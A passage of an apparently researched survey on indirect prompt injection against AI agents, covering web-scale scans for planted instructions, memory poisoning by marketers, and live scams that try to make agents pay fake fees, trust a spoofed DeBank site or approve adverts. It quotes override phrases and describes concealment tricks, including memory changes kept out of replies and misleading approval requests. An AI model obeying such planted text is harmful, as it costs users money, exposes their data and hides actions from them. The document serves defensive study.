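A malicious instruction that an agent stores can later cause a forbidden action or a corrupted answer. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), an agent stored a rule while answering questions about a document. The rule later made it add the attacker's account to a calendar event, which exposed the details of the meeting. Companies have also tried to corrupt answers. Over 60 days, Microsoft identified 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. The companies put the prompts in links, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in.

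These were real attempts by ordinary businesses, but Microsoft didn't measure how often they worked, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Unlike an instruction planted in a page, the text arrives as the user's own request, so a model that perfectly separated user messages from web content would still follow it.

Criminal use of memory poisoning seems to be rarer. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most demonstrations come from security researchers and that attackers don't yet use the technique broadly. This fits Microsoft's findings if marketers adopted memory poisoning before criminals did.

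### Taking control of the agent's actions

Behavioural control covers explicit commands that make an agent act for the attacker. Franklin and colleagues divide it into three kinds of attack: jailbreaks placed in outside content, theft of private data, and the creation of extra agents under the attacker's influence.

Data theft follows the same pattern as the example of the forum post and the bank account. Franklin and colleagues cite a case study in which a single email led Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot, to send the private information in its prompt to a destination the attacker controlled. A web page can carry the same kind of instruction as the email.

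The attack in *LoginTrap* looks more like routine browsing. The attacker copies a genuine web page and adds a pop-up saying that visitors must log in to continue. The user's task doesn't require a login, but the agent may treat logging in as the next step and click. A form then asks for personal details, and the agent fills it in with information from its user. Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 86% across the models they tested, even though they assume the attacker knows neither the user's task nor which model the agent runs. They started with the agent already on the copied page, so an attacker would need search poisoning or a misleading link to bring it there.

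Attacks that create extra agents rely on systems in which one agent can start others and assign them work. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, a programming agent reads an instruction in a code repository to start a "critic" that will review the code, along with instructions for the critic to follow. The critic has the same permissions as the agent that started it and may approve malicious code. The closest experiments they cite redirected work to agents that the user never meant to involve. They call this early evidence and say that the mechanism needs more study.

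### One page and many agents

In the simplest case, one page affects many agents because they all read it. Each makes its own mistake, and the losses add up. Shared memory extends the page's reach. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes that users and services often share a knowledge base, so one poisoned entry can affect people whose agents never opened the page.

Franklin and colleagues use "systemic" for attacks in which agents react to a shared signal or to each other and produce a failure larger than the sum of their individual mistakes. Suppose an attacker publishes a fake financial report. Some trading agents read it and sell, the price falls, and other agents that never read the report sell because of the fall. The attacker would profit if they had bet on a lower price.

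The main precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off rapid trading between algorithms. It shows that automated traders can amplify a shock, but the order was genuine and the algorithms were not language models reading web pages. A 2024 study by Gu and others, also cited in the paper, is more relevant. An altered image in one agent's memory spread through conversations between pairs of agents until nearly all of them were misbehaving. The study doesn't show that an attack would spread this way between agents from different companies, with different software and owners.

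Other systemic traps are at a similar stage. An attacker might split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces across several pages, so that it becomes complete only when a group of agents combines its findings. Franklin and colleagues call this attack hypothetical. An attacker could also use many fake agents to sway a group decision. Something similar has happened in navigation apps, where fake drivers created false traffic reports that diverted real cars, but again no AI agents were involved.

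### Misleading the person who approves

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing something risky, and human-in-the-loop traps target that person. A misled agent could send so many requests that the user starts approving them without reading, or describe a harmful change in technical language that a non-expert is likely to accept. Both would exploit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. With the user's approval, a forbidden action can pass a check that would otherwise have stopped it.

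Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report in which hidden instructions made text-summarising tools present commands for installing ransomware as steps to fix a problem. The tools did nothing forbidden, but their answers were corrupted and would cause harm if users followed them.

An attack can also keep the user from learning what the agent did. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied emails that plant a false memory in an assistant. Assistants usually describe what they have done, which would reveal the attack, so the researchers trained a model to write emails that both changed the memory and kept the change out of the reply. They counted an attack as successful only if the false memory also affected a later session. In 56 test cases, 87.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 succeeded. They expect other kinds of content to work too,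 but they tested only email.

If the model writes the message asking the user to approve an action, planted text may affect both the action and its description. For a payment, ordinary code can instead copy the recipient and amount directly from the pending transaction. The user may still click without reading, but the details on the screen will match the payment.

### Overlaps and gaps in the taxonomy

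Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. A hidden command to email a file is content injection because of how it reaches the model, and also behavioural control because of the action it is meant to cause. *LoginTrap* combines a false claim about the page with a forbidden action. Counting attacks by category would therefore give misleading totals unless each attack could be counted in more than one category.

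*AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for testing AI security agents, records the kind of deception separately from the channel that carries it, such as visible text, a comment or metadata. A tester can move a false claim from a comment to a visible sentence and see whether the result changes. This separation makes the framework better suited to experiments than the six categories, which are more useful for checking whether a defence has neglected part of the agent, such as its memory.

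Forged page data is harder to classify. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who predicts which number the agent's software will give to a button or link, and plants text that imitates the software's own entry for a page element. An agent asked to summarise product reviews may then click something the attacker chose. The attack worked on three real products, including Anthropic's Chrome extension. The nearest category is semantic manipulation, because the planted text contains no command, but the result is an action the user never requested. A check on the click itself might catch the attack even if a filter trained to find instructions misses it.

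## What scans of the public web have found

Researchers can estimate how common planted instructions are by searching an archive of the web for their typical wording. Most such studies use Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. In the most detailed one, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as forum.example.com).

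### Searching 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues began with phrases from earlier research and published attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". They swapped in alternative words, such as "commands" for "instructions", which gave them 3,963 phrases. They chose keyword matching because running an AI classifier over more than a billion pages would have cost too much.

The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them harmless, because tutorials, news articles and code samples quote the same phrases. To separate these out, two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording, surroundings and carrier, and labelled many of the groups as a whole. They checked the unresolved cases one by one, asking whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only described such an instruction. They confirmed 12,075 instructions (43% of the matches) on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

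The reviewers accepted all 5,408 matches in HTTP headers without checking them. This is reasonable, since a server has no ordinary reason to send "ignore all previous instructions" in a header, but it means that about 45% of the 12,075 total depends on the phrase match alone.

The rates are low:

pages: 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million

hosts: 285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million

At that rate, an agent that opened 50 random pages a day would come across a planted instruction about once every seven years. A million such agents would come across about 400 a day in total.

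But real agents don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest concentration among sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job boards, web hosts and shops had elevated rates even among some more popular sites, while banks and airlines had fairly low ones. HUMAN Security found that agents mostly request product and search pages, so the rate for shops probably matters more than the average.

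Common Crawl finds pages through links, sitemaps and feeds, so it misses servers that nothing links to. To reach some of those, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan network addresses for connected machines. This raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. That total can't be turned into a rate, because the researchers searched both services only for pages that matched their phrases.

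Many of the added hosts also look alike. The same wording, which tells a model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and 1,017 hosts send an instruction in a header called X-LLM. The two groups are probably the same servers, and they may share an operator or a piece of software.

Khodayari and colleagues grouped similarly worded instructions into templates and found that 54 templates covered 95% of the instructions. The most common, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. The security company Forcepoint also saw shared templates in its own investigation and took them as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their data. Site owners copying the same joke or advice from one another would leave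 a similar pattern.

### What the instructions ask for

The researchers sorted all 15,387 instructions by apparent purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content or reuse it |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
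| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or give it a good review |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or a secret key |

The rows add up to more than 20,000 because one instruction can have several labels. For example, one site tells models to return random numbers and adds that anyone who trains a model on its content gives up their own intellectual property. That text fits both the disruption and data protection labels.

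Few of the instructions would do serious damage even if a capable agent obeyed them. The disruption category includes 157 that resemble computer commands, some of which would delete files or database tables. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the developer's standing instructions and four target secrets. The commands and theft attempts appear on at most 151 pages, which would be about one page in eight million even if all of them came from Common Crawl.

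Most of the theft attempts are also crude. One is an instruction for the model to email a copy of its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

Attempts to influence reputations are more common and more practical, since they only have to distort the model's answer. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,040 instructions to promote content or a product and 502 to give a positive review. Another 542, on just two hosts, are instructions to cite the page as an authority. Job candidates or their supporters placed 48, including one to give a perfect score and deduct five points from every rival.

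### Instructions from site owners

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions. People who supplied listings, such as job adverts, to someone else's platform placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%.

The breakdown by host differs from the breakdown by page, because an operator can add one header to thousands of pages at once. Operators account for 179 of the 285 affected hosts, listings for 25 and comments for 81. So on 37% of the hosts, an outsider had put the instruction on someone else's site, as in the example of the forum post and the bank account, although few of these outsiders were trying to steal anything.

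Many site operators try to keep AI companies from copying their content, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI crawlers don't consistently obey it. Operators can also plant instructions in their pages to discourage scrapers or spoil the data they collect. One site owner wrote "LLM scrapers, get lost" in capital letters. A musician asked AI systems to stream a song several billion times instead of ingesting it.

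The 2,141 instructions about personal information are spread across 1,501 hosts. The 2,051 instructions about copyright are more concentrated, appearing on 357 hosts, a pattern the researchers consider consistent with larger publishers.

Other operators want to know whether a visitor is an AI system. One job advert tells AI assistants to begin any application with a set phrase and asks human readers to ignore this instruction. An employer who receives that phrase knows that software wrote the letter. A more elaborate version, called a honeypot, tells the visitor to request another page and include its model name and the answer to a sum. An ordinary crawler would not do this, so a correct answer is strong evidence that a language model read the text.

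Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as an offensive purpose, but making a model produce nonsense is also an obvious way to ruin a scraper's data. Their offensive total therefore probably includes many instructions written by site owners defending their work. They describe the conflict between content owners and automated data collection as the main setting for instructions aimed at models, and argue for an enforceable, machine-readable way to state terms of access.

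The motive behind an instruction makes little difference to a user whose agent obeys it. A site owner may write one for crawlers that collect training data, but an agent comparing prices for a customer will read it too. If that agent returns random numbers, the customer gets a useless answer and the shop may lose a sale.

### Where the text sits and how long it stays

Of the 15,387 instructions, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, mostly in a field named X-AI. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, 1,996 in structured data, 675 in code comments, and 221 in metadata.

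Many agents receive just the page, without its headers, so the most common carrier is also one of the least likely to affect them.

Seventy percent of the instructions were in headers, structured data, comments or metadata, which browsers don't display. In January 2026 the researchers opened the pages that had instructions in ordinary page elements and found 2,703 of these instructions hidden and 236 visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and the remaining 86 were on pages that would not load. The most common hiding methods were low colour contrast, covering the text with another element and placing it outside the visible area.

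The count of hidden text may be somewhat high because the researchers included text whose contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for normal-size text. Most people can still read plenty of pale grey text that falls below that ratio.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to find out how old the instructions were. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

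These percentages leave out instructions that were added and removed before October 2025, so they overstate how long a typical instruction lasts. The January check suggests faster turnover for text inside pages. About a third of the instructions in ordinary elements had gone, in some cases because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

### Whether models follow the text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these real instructions influence models. They picked 100 different instructions and one page containing each, then asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs: plain text, HTML, an outline of the rendered page (a "snapshot"), and the raw response, including headers. The researchers read each result to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

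The first two columns below give their results. The last column recalculates the rate after leaving out runs that ended in an error.

| Representation | Instruction followed | Runs with errors | Followed, without the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Outline (snapshot) | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Some HTML and raw responses caused errors because they exceeded the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. A model that produces no usable answer can't obey an instruction, so the low rates for these two forms reflect both cases where the model resisted and cases where it failed to answer.

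Leaving out the errors raises both rates slightly, and plain text remains almost three times as risky as HTML. This correction is accurate only if the failed runs would have gone like the others. The true rates could be higher, because small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to follow instructions. A model with a larger context window would read those pages in full.

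The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of the markup and styling that can reveal hidden text.

The plain-text rate may itself understate how susceptible the model is. A text extractor normally discards headers and comments, as it did with the comment on Saxton's page about bin collections. If some of the 100 instructions were in headers or comments, the model never saw them in plain text, yet those runs were counted as cases in which it did not obey.

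Model size also made a difference. The three smallest models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Across all four representations, the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed 0.6%. They were also the most likely to point out the attack, doing so in 25% of runs. But in six runs a model identified the planted instruction and still followed it, for example by switching to German, so an answer that warns of an attack may still be affected by it.

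Summarising a page tests only one part of what an agent does. The models had no tools, so they could not have carried out an instruction to delete files or send an email. The test also did not measure whether planted text would change a later action, such as which link an agent clicks after reading the page. The success rate could be higher or lower for a complete agent. Such an agent may have protections that these models lacked, but it also takes many steps and can do more harm at each one.

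The result also depends on the instructions. Most were blunt, and nobody had adapted them to a particular model or task. The 3.9% rate measures how models respond to text now on the web, which is much easier to resist than an attacker who rewrites the wording until it works.

### Google's scan and the trend

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage seemed out of place on the page, and had people review the results. As in the study by Khodayari and colleagues, a simple phrase search mostly turned up harmless material, especially articles about prompt injection.

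The remaining cases included pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to turn AI agents away. One site directed AI readers to a page that streams text forever, presumably to waste their resources. Some cases were helpful, such as a site owner asking AI systems to add context to their summaries.

Google also found a small number of malicious instructions that aimed to steal data or delete files. They were unsophisticated, and most appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

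Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year. However, Google published no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the numbers were as small as 25 and 33, a few site owners could account for the whole change. The contents of Common Crawl also vary from month to month.

SecurityWeek reported the 32% figure as an increase in injection attempts, but Google counted detections in archived pages. That count doesn't show how many agents visited the pages or what happened to those agents. Google's researchers expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are now more useful targets and attackers can automate their work. Their forecast is plausible, but the 32% figure alone is weak evidence for it.

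Security companies that look for attacks find worse examples. Forcepoint described ten in the same week as Google's report, including instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported cases from its own monitoring data, including an attempt to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. These reports show that serious attempts exist, but they don't give a rate. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated how common planted instructions are on the public web.

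### Headers and files written for AI

A later scan covered only HTTP headers. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, written for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header aimed at AI systems. Almost all of these headers were ordinary pointers to another resource, such as a file describing the site or a server offering agents extra tools.

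Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 were pranks. This fits fairly well with the earlier study, in which Khodayari and colleagues found header instructions on at most 179 Common Crawl hosts in a sample about five and a half times as large. The comparison is rough because the number of sites in a sample isn't proportional to the number of pages, and the two searches used different criteria.

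One of the most realistic cases is AgentPwn, a research honeypot described in IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. Its header contains an instruction, presented as part of a security check, to run a command that downloads and runs a legitimate tool for finding exposed passwords and unsafe settings. An agent that obeys the header has a serious weakness, because a criminal could use the same approach with a harmful program.

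Andrews also tried test headers on three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was online, exposed the models to the headers, but by default the models did not act on them. When the user's prompt said to follow the site's directions, the models obeyed the headers in 7 of 9 runs. The sample is tiny, and in those runs the user had given the site some authority. Still, people do write requests such as "follow the setup guide on this page", and an agent then has to work out which of the site's instructions the user meant.

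Other researchers have searched llms.txt files, which websites can use to give AI systems a short guide to their pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of them. Ten matched the strictest test for instructions aimed at a model, but only four were genuine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*. Someone had planted the text in all four to make a point. Another 3,793 files contained milder guidance, such as a request to focus on certain pages.

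In October 2026, Andrews's company found two injection attempts in the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites, or about 18 per million. The other scan found about 7 per million, and the figure for ordinary web content is 11 per million hosts. The counts are too small to draw much from these differences.

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, found that 97% of the llms.txt files in its data received no requests in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *97% Of LLMS.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows*. Coding agents made 10% of the requests the remaining files received, and bots that fetch pages for AI search made about 1%. An attacker who used llms.txt would therefore reach few systems, but these would include coding agents that can run commands.

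### What keyword searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues present their figures as a lower bound. Searching for known phrases works well for finding pranks and open protests, which don't need to be disguised. Attackers who want to steal data have good reason to avoid familiar wording, so finding few of them in these scans is weak evidence that skilled attackers are absent.

The choice of search phrases also affects which kinds of instructions researchers find. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the instructions found were attempts to override the model's task. That figure is high partly because many of the search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions". Such phrases would not find false facts, slanted marketing copy or forged login prompts.

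The searches also have gaps in language and format. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search may miss instructions that are not in English, and Google describes Common Crawl as a collection from the English-speaking web. Neither search covers instructions inside images, which can affect agents that work from screenshots.

Cloaking is harder to correct for, because a server that recognises Common Crawl's crawler can send it a clean page and send the planted text only to a particular AI agent. Many sites can already tell visitors apart. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified it as one. Those sites don't necessarily cloak their pages, but a site that does would need to make the same distinction.

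Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. Those owners may include the ones who object most strongly to scraping, so the scans probably undercount defensive instructions too. The login barrier excludes most content on LinkedIn, Facebook and X, where any member can write text that an AI browser logged in to someone else's account can read. Google says people have already seen planted instructions on social media, and it has promised a separate study of them.

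## Reports of live campaigns against agents

Scans show how often planted instructions occur on the public web. Security companies also publish accounts of individual pages, explaining what the operator wanted and how the page was meant to work. ThreatLabz, the research team of the cloud security company Zscaler, published two of the most detailed accounts in July 2026. One describes a page designed to make agents pay for a worthless software licence, and the other describes a page designed to make them recommend a fake financial site.

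### A $3 fee for a Python library

The licence scam targeted coding agents. Its operator invented a Python library called requests-secure-v2, whose name resembles that of the popular Requests library, and built a documentation page for it. The operator filled the page's HTML with phrases that developers search for when an installation fails, so that the page would rank high when an agent searched for a fix.

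The demand for money appeared in several places where an agent opening the page could read it. The structured metadata described the site as a software application and presented a $3 developer licence as the fix for a missing-key error, with a link to a checkout page at Stripe, a legitimate payment company. A block of off-screen text repeated the instructions. The operator gave this block an internal name that suggests a Python error report.

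The purchase therefore looked like a routine step in fixing an error. Programming agents often install missing components and set up keys, so a model could treat the payment as part of the user's task. Zscaler adds that some agents may trust structured metadata more than ordinary page text, though this varies between agents.

The page also accepted ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A script sent about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet, then generated and displayed a fake key. An agent that had paid could then tell its user that the problem was solved. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a comment in the code labelled this step as fake key generation, so the operator knew the key was worthless.

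Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a site of this kind. The other nine sites had themes such as restaurant bookings, visa applications and image licences. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low prices, between $1 and $5, may be deliberate. Payments that small are unlikely to set off a fraud alert and would fit within a typical agent's spending limit.

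### Testing the licence scam

To test whether the page worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. The agent's standing instructions were to help developers with coding problems and to decide which tools to use. It ran in an isolated sandbox with no real money and had no spending limit.

The four models that paid were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and two open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The Llama models date from 2024, but the Gemini models are newer, so the weakness was not confined to old open models.

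The lack of a spending limit probably made little difference, since a $3 payment would pass most limits. The agent's freedom to pay without asking matters more. If each payment had needed approval, a user could have asked why a library for web requests cost money.

Zscaler doesn't say whether it ran each model more than once. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a single run can miss a weakness. A model that pays in one run out of ten would pass a single trial 90% of the time and ten trials in a row about 35% of the time. Some of the 22 models that didn't pay might do so on another attempt.

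The report also gives no result for a version of the page without the hidden text. Because the visible page also contained a payment request, a model that paid may have followed the planted instructions, or it may have been misled by the false documentation, as a human developer might be. Zscaler attributes the payments to the planted instructions, but its published results are consistent with either explanation. The report doesn't state which page representation the models received, although that determines whether off-screen text reaches them.

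### A false DeBank site

The other page impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its address combined DeBank's name with the ending ".auction". As in the licence scam, the operator used keywords to attract searches and structured metadata to support the deception. The metadata gave the site's name as DeBank and falsely listed the real company's address as its publisher.

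A hidden block near the bottom of the page contained instructions for language models to ignore earlier directions, treat the site as the authoritative home of DeBank and rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and "Is DeBank safe?". Models were also to avoid mentioning the word "auction", the part of the site's address most likely to make a reader suspicious.

This attack needs only a corrupted answer that sends the user to the impostor. Zscaler also warns that a system might store the page as a trusted source and use it to answer later questions.

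For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tools, asked the same 26 models which addresses they trusted for DeBank, and varied the other material it gave them.

| Material supplied with the fake site | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The official DeBank site | None |
| Other web sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| Nothing else | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The official site seems to have given the models something to check the impostor against, but the size of that benefit is uncertain because there was only one failure in each of the other conditions. GPT-5.4 was fooled when it had other sources but not when it saw the fake site alone, which is odd if extra context helps. Repeated runs could have shown whether the other sources misled it or the difference was chance.

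The wording of the task probably also made the models more careful, because Zscaler asked them to identify trusted addresses. A user is more likely to ask an agent to open DeBank and check a balance, and a model might examine the address less closely during a task like that.

### An advert written to pass AI review

An attacker may also target an agent that works for a company. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to get an AI advert-review system to approve the page. One piece of text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert. If the attack worked, the victims would be the people who saw the advert and bought the glasses.

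The operator repeated much the same message, disguised in different ways. Some copies were invisible to people. Others split a sentence across several page elements, swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, or gave the instruction in several languages. The page also used a script that decoded its text after a delay, by which time a security scanner might have finished. This variety helps an attacker who doesn't know how the reviewing system works, because only one copy has to get through.

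Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for building and hiding planted instructions, but most of the pages it found were simple. About three-quarters contained a single instruction, and 85.2% of the methods used to persuade the model were social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the request as a security update. The most common delivery method was to leave the text in plain view.

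The glasses page is good evidence of serious intent, since its operator had a product to sell and worked hard to avoid detection, but it does not show that the attack succeeded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past an ad-checking system in use.

### Serious attempts and jokes

Unit 42 rates the severity of an attack by the attacker's intent, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent that reads the page has access to a database. The most common intent in Unit 42's data was to make a model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Data destruction made up 14.2% of intents, and attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5%.

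These shares are hard to interpret because Unit 42 gives no totals and doesn't say whether it counted pages or individual instructions. If it counted instructions, the glasses page alone could account for much of the content moderation share.

Forcepoint's ten cases, published in April 2026, are just as mixed. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, delete what appears to be a backup folder, open a site's administration page and reveal a secret key. It also includes a page with instructions to write a poem about corn, another with instructions to use the word "cows" throughout a summary, and a third with the label "AI funnies" in its code.

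Even some of the alarming examples have innocent explanations. The page with the request for a secret key also contains an instruction to the model not to reveal "the flag". Players in hacking contests search for a hidden string called a flag, so the text may belong to a puzzle. Sewani interprets the same words as an attempt to hide the attack.

He also argues that the exact amount, link and steps in the PayPal instruction show that its author meant it for immediate use. But precise instructions are easy to write. A $5,000 payment is also far more likely than the licence scam's $3 payment to exceed a spending limit or need the user's approval, which suggests that the operator of the licence scam thought harder about how agents pay.

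Sewani concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he doesn't document any agent taking one. Help Net Security reported that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Businesses that want assistants to remember them

The clearest evidence of organised use comes from marketing. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants and traced the practice to free, ready-made tools. One was a software package that adds "Summarize with AI" buttons with a memory instruction built into the link. A business could adopt the method by installing a plugin. The package's promoters called such tools an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", referring to search-engine optimisation.

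The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store full marketing copy, including a list of product features.

Microsoft found the prompts by examining AI-related links in email traffic, so its count is weak evidence of how many websites carry such buttons. It demonstrated the effect with a made-up site, which an assistant stored in its memory as a trusted source. Microsoft also says several behaviours reported earlier no longer work in its own assistant, Copilot.

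These links have no effect unless a user clicks them. Microsoft published a search query that companies can use to find employees who clicked, but didn't report how many people clicked or whether anyone later acted on a biased recommendation.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are also working on ready-made tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes programs advertised on closed forums that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

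The web-page tool is designed for malicious adverts. A harmless page could still deliver the attack, because the planted text would arrive in an advert that loads separately. In one sample, the seller used the alternative text of the advert's image for an instruction to collect passwords from the user's files. The calendar tool relies on software that adds invitations automatically, so an assistant could read the planted text before its user accepts the meeting.

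The quality of the tools is uncertain. One PDF contains an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address, but Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process text stored in that part of the file. At $3 per payment, a subscriber would need 50 successes a month to cover the $150 fee. The seller collects that fee whether or not the tool works, so the adverts show that someone expects demand but do not establish that buyers are making money.

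Proofpoint suggests that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works well. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection has come from research and speculation, not from observed attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026, last revised in November) likewise notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

Criminals seem to be getting more interested in attacking agents. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%, while discussion of AI in general rose by 45%. It isn't clear how much of the 67% rise concerned injection,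 and criminals also discuss agents as tools for their own hacking.

### From a planted page to a loss

A planted instruction costs a user money only if the user's agent reads it, the model follows it, and the payment goes through. Evidence that one step happened doesn't show that the next one did. The table shows which steps each report has evidence for.

| Report | Attack material found | Read by a user's agent | Obeyed | Confirmed loss |
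|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | Live pages | No evidence | In a sandbox only | None |
| Unit 42 | Live pages | No evidence | No evidence | None |
| Forcepoint | Live pages | No evidence | No evidence | None |
| Microsoft | Links in emails | Clicks not reported | In a demonstration | None |
| Proofpoint | Tools and samples | No evidence | No evidence | None |

The three companies' lists also overlap, so their 34 cases include 32 distinct ones. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both include the site that asks for $5,000. Unit 42 had already reported one of the ten sites that Zscaler linked to the licence scam, describing it as an attempt to make agents buy running shoes for $45.

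Two companies found each of these pages, which supports the basic claim that the pages existed. According to Unit 42, the hidden text on the running-shoe page presented the purchase as part of a test that the agent would fail if it delayed. This may have been a pretext, but it is also consistent with an attempt to measure which agents obey.

The wallet in the licence scam comes closest to evidence of a loss. Zscaler found that it had received payments, but these were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggested that the operator had used the wallet in earlier attacks. SC Media confirms that no payment matched the 0.0012 ether on the page. Ethereum transactions are public, so this is fairly good evidence that the cryptocurrency option had not worked by then, at least at the advertised price.

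But the wallet's records don't include payments made through the Stripe checkout, which only Stripe and the operator can see. Zscaler's report also doesn't give the amounts or senders of the larger transfers. They may have come from victims of an older scam, or through one of the related sites if it used the same wallet and charged more.

Some later accounts overstate the evidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. One summary, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, cites Zscaler's two campaigns and describes them as "resulting in financial losses". The only agent payments in Zscaler's report took place in Zscaler's own sandbox, so an incident count based on the monitor would include a loss that the report doesn't support. Another summary, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation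 Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives the number of companies as more than 50, but Microsoft counted 31 companies and about 50 prompts.

A security alert by the company Rescana lists a much larger claim among its references, a LinkedIn post titled "Morse Code Tricked AI Agents into Wiring $175K in Crypto". The title alone doesn't establish who lost the money, whether a web page was involved, or whether the transfer happened.

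None of these reports confirms that a user lost money because an agent obeyed a web page, but such losses may have occurred without being confirmed. A victim might not notice a $3 charge, or might take it for a legitimate fee, especially if the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. The security companies mostly see the planted pages, and the companies that run the agents and process the payments hold the records that would confirm a loss.

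### Who publishes the reports

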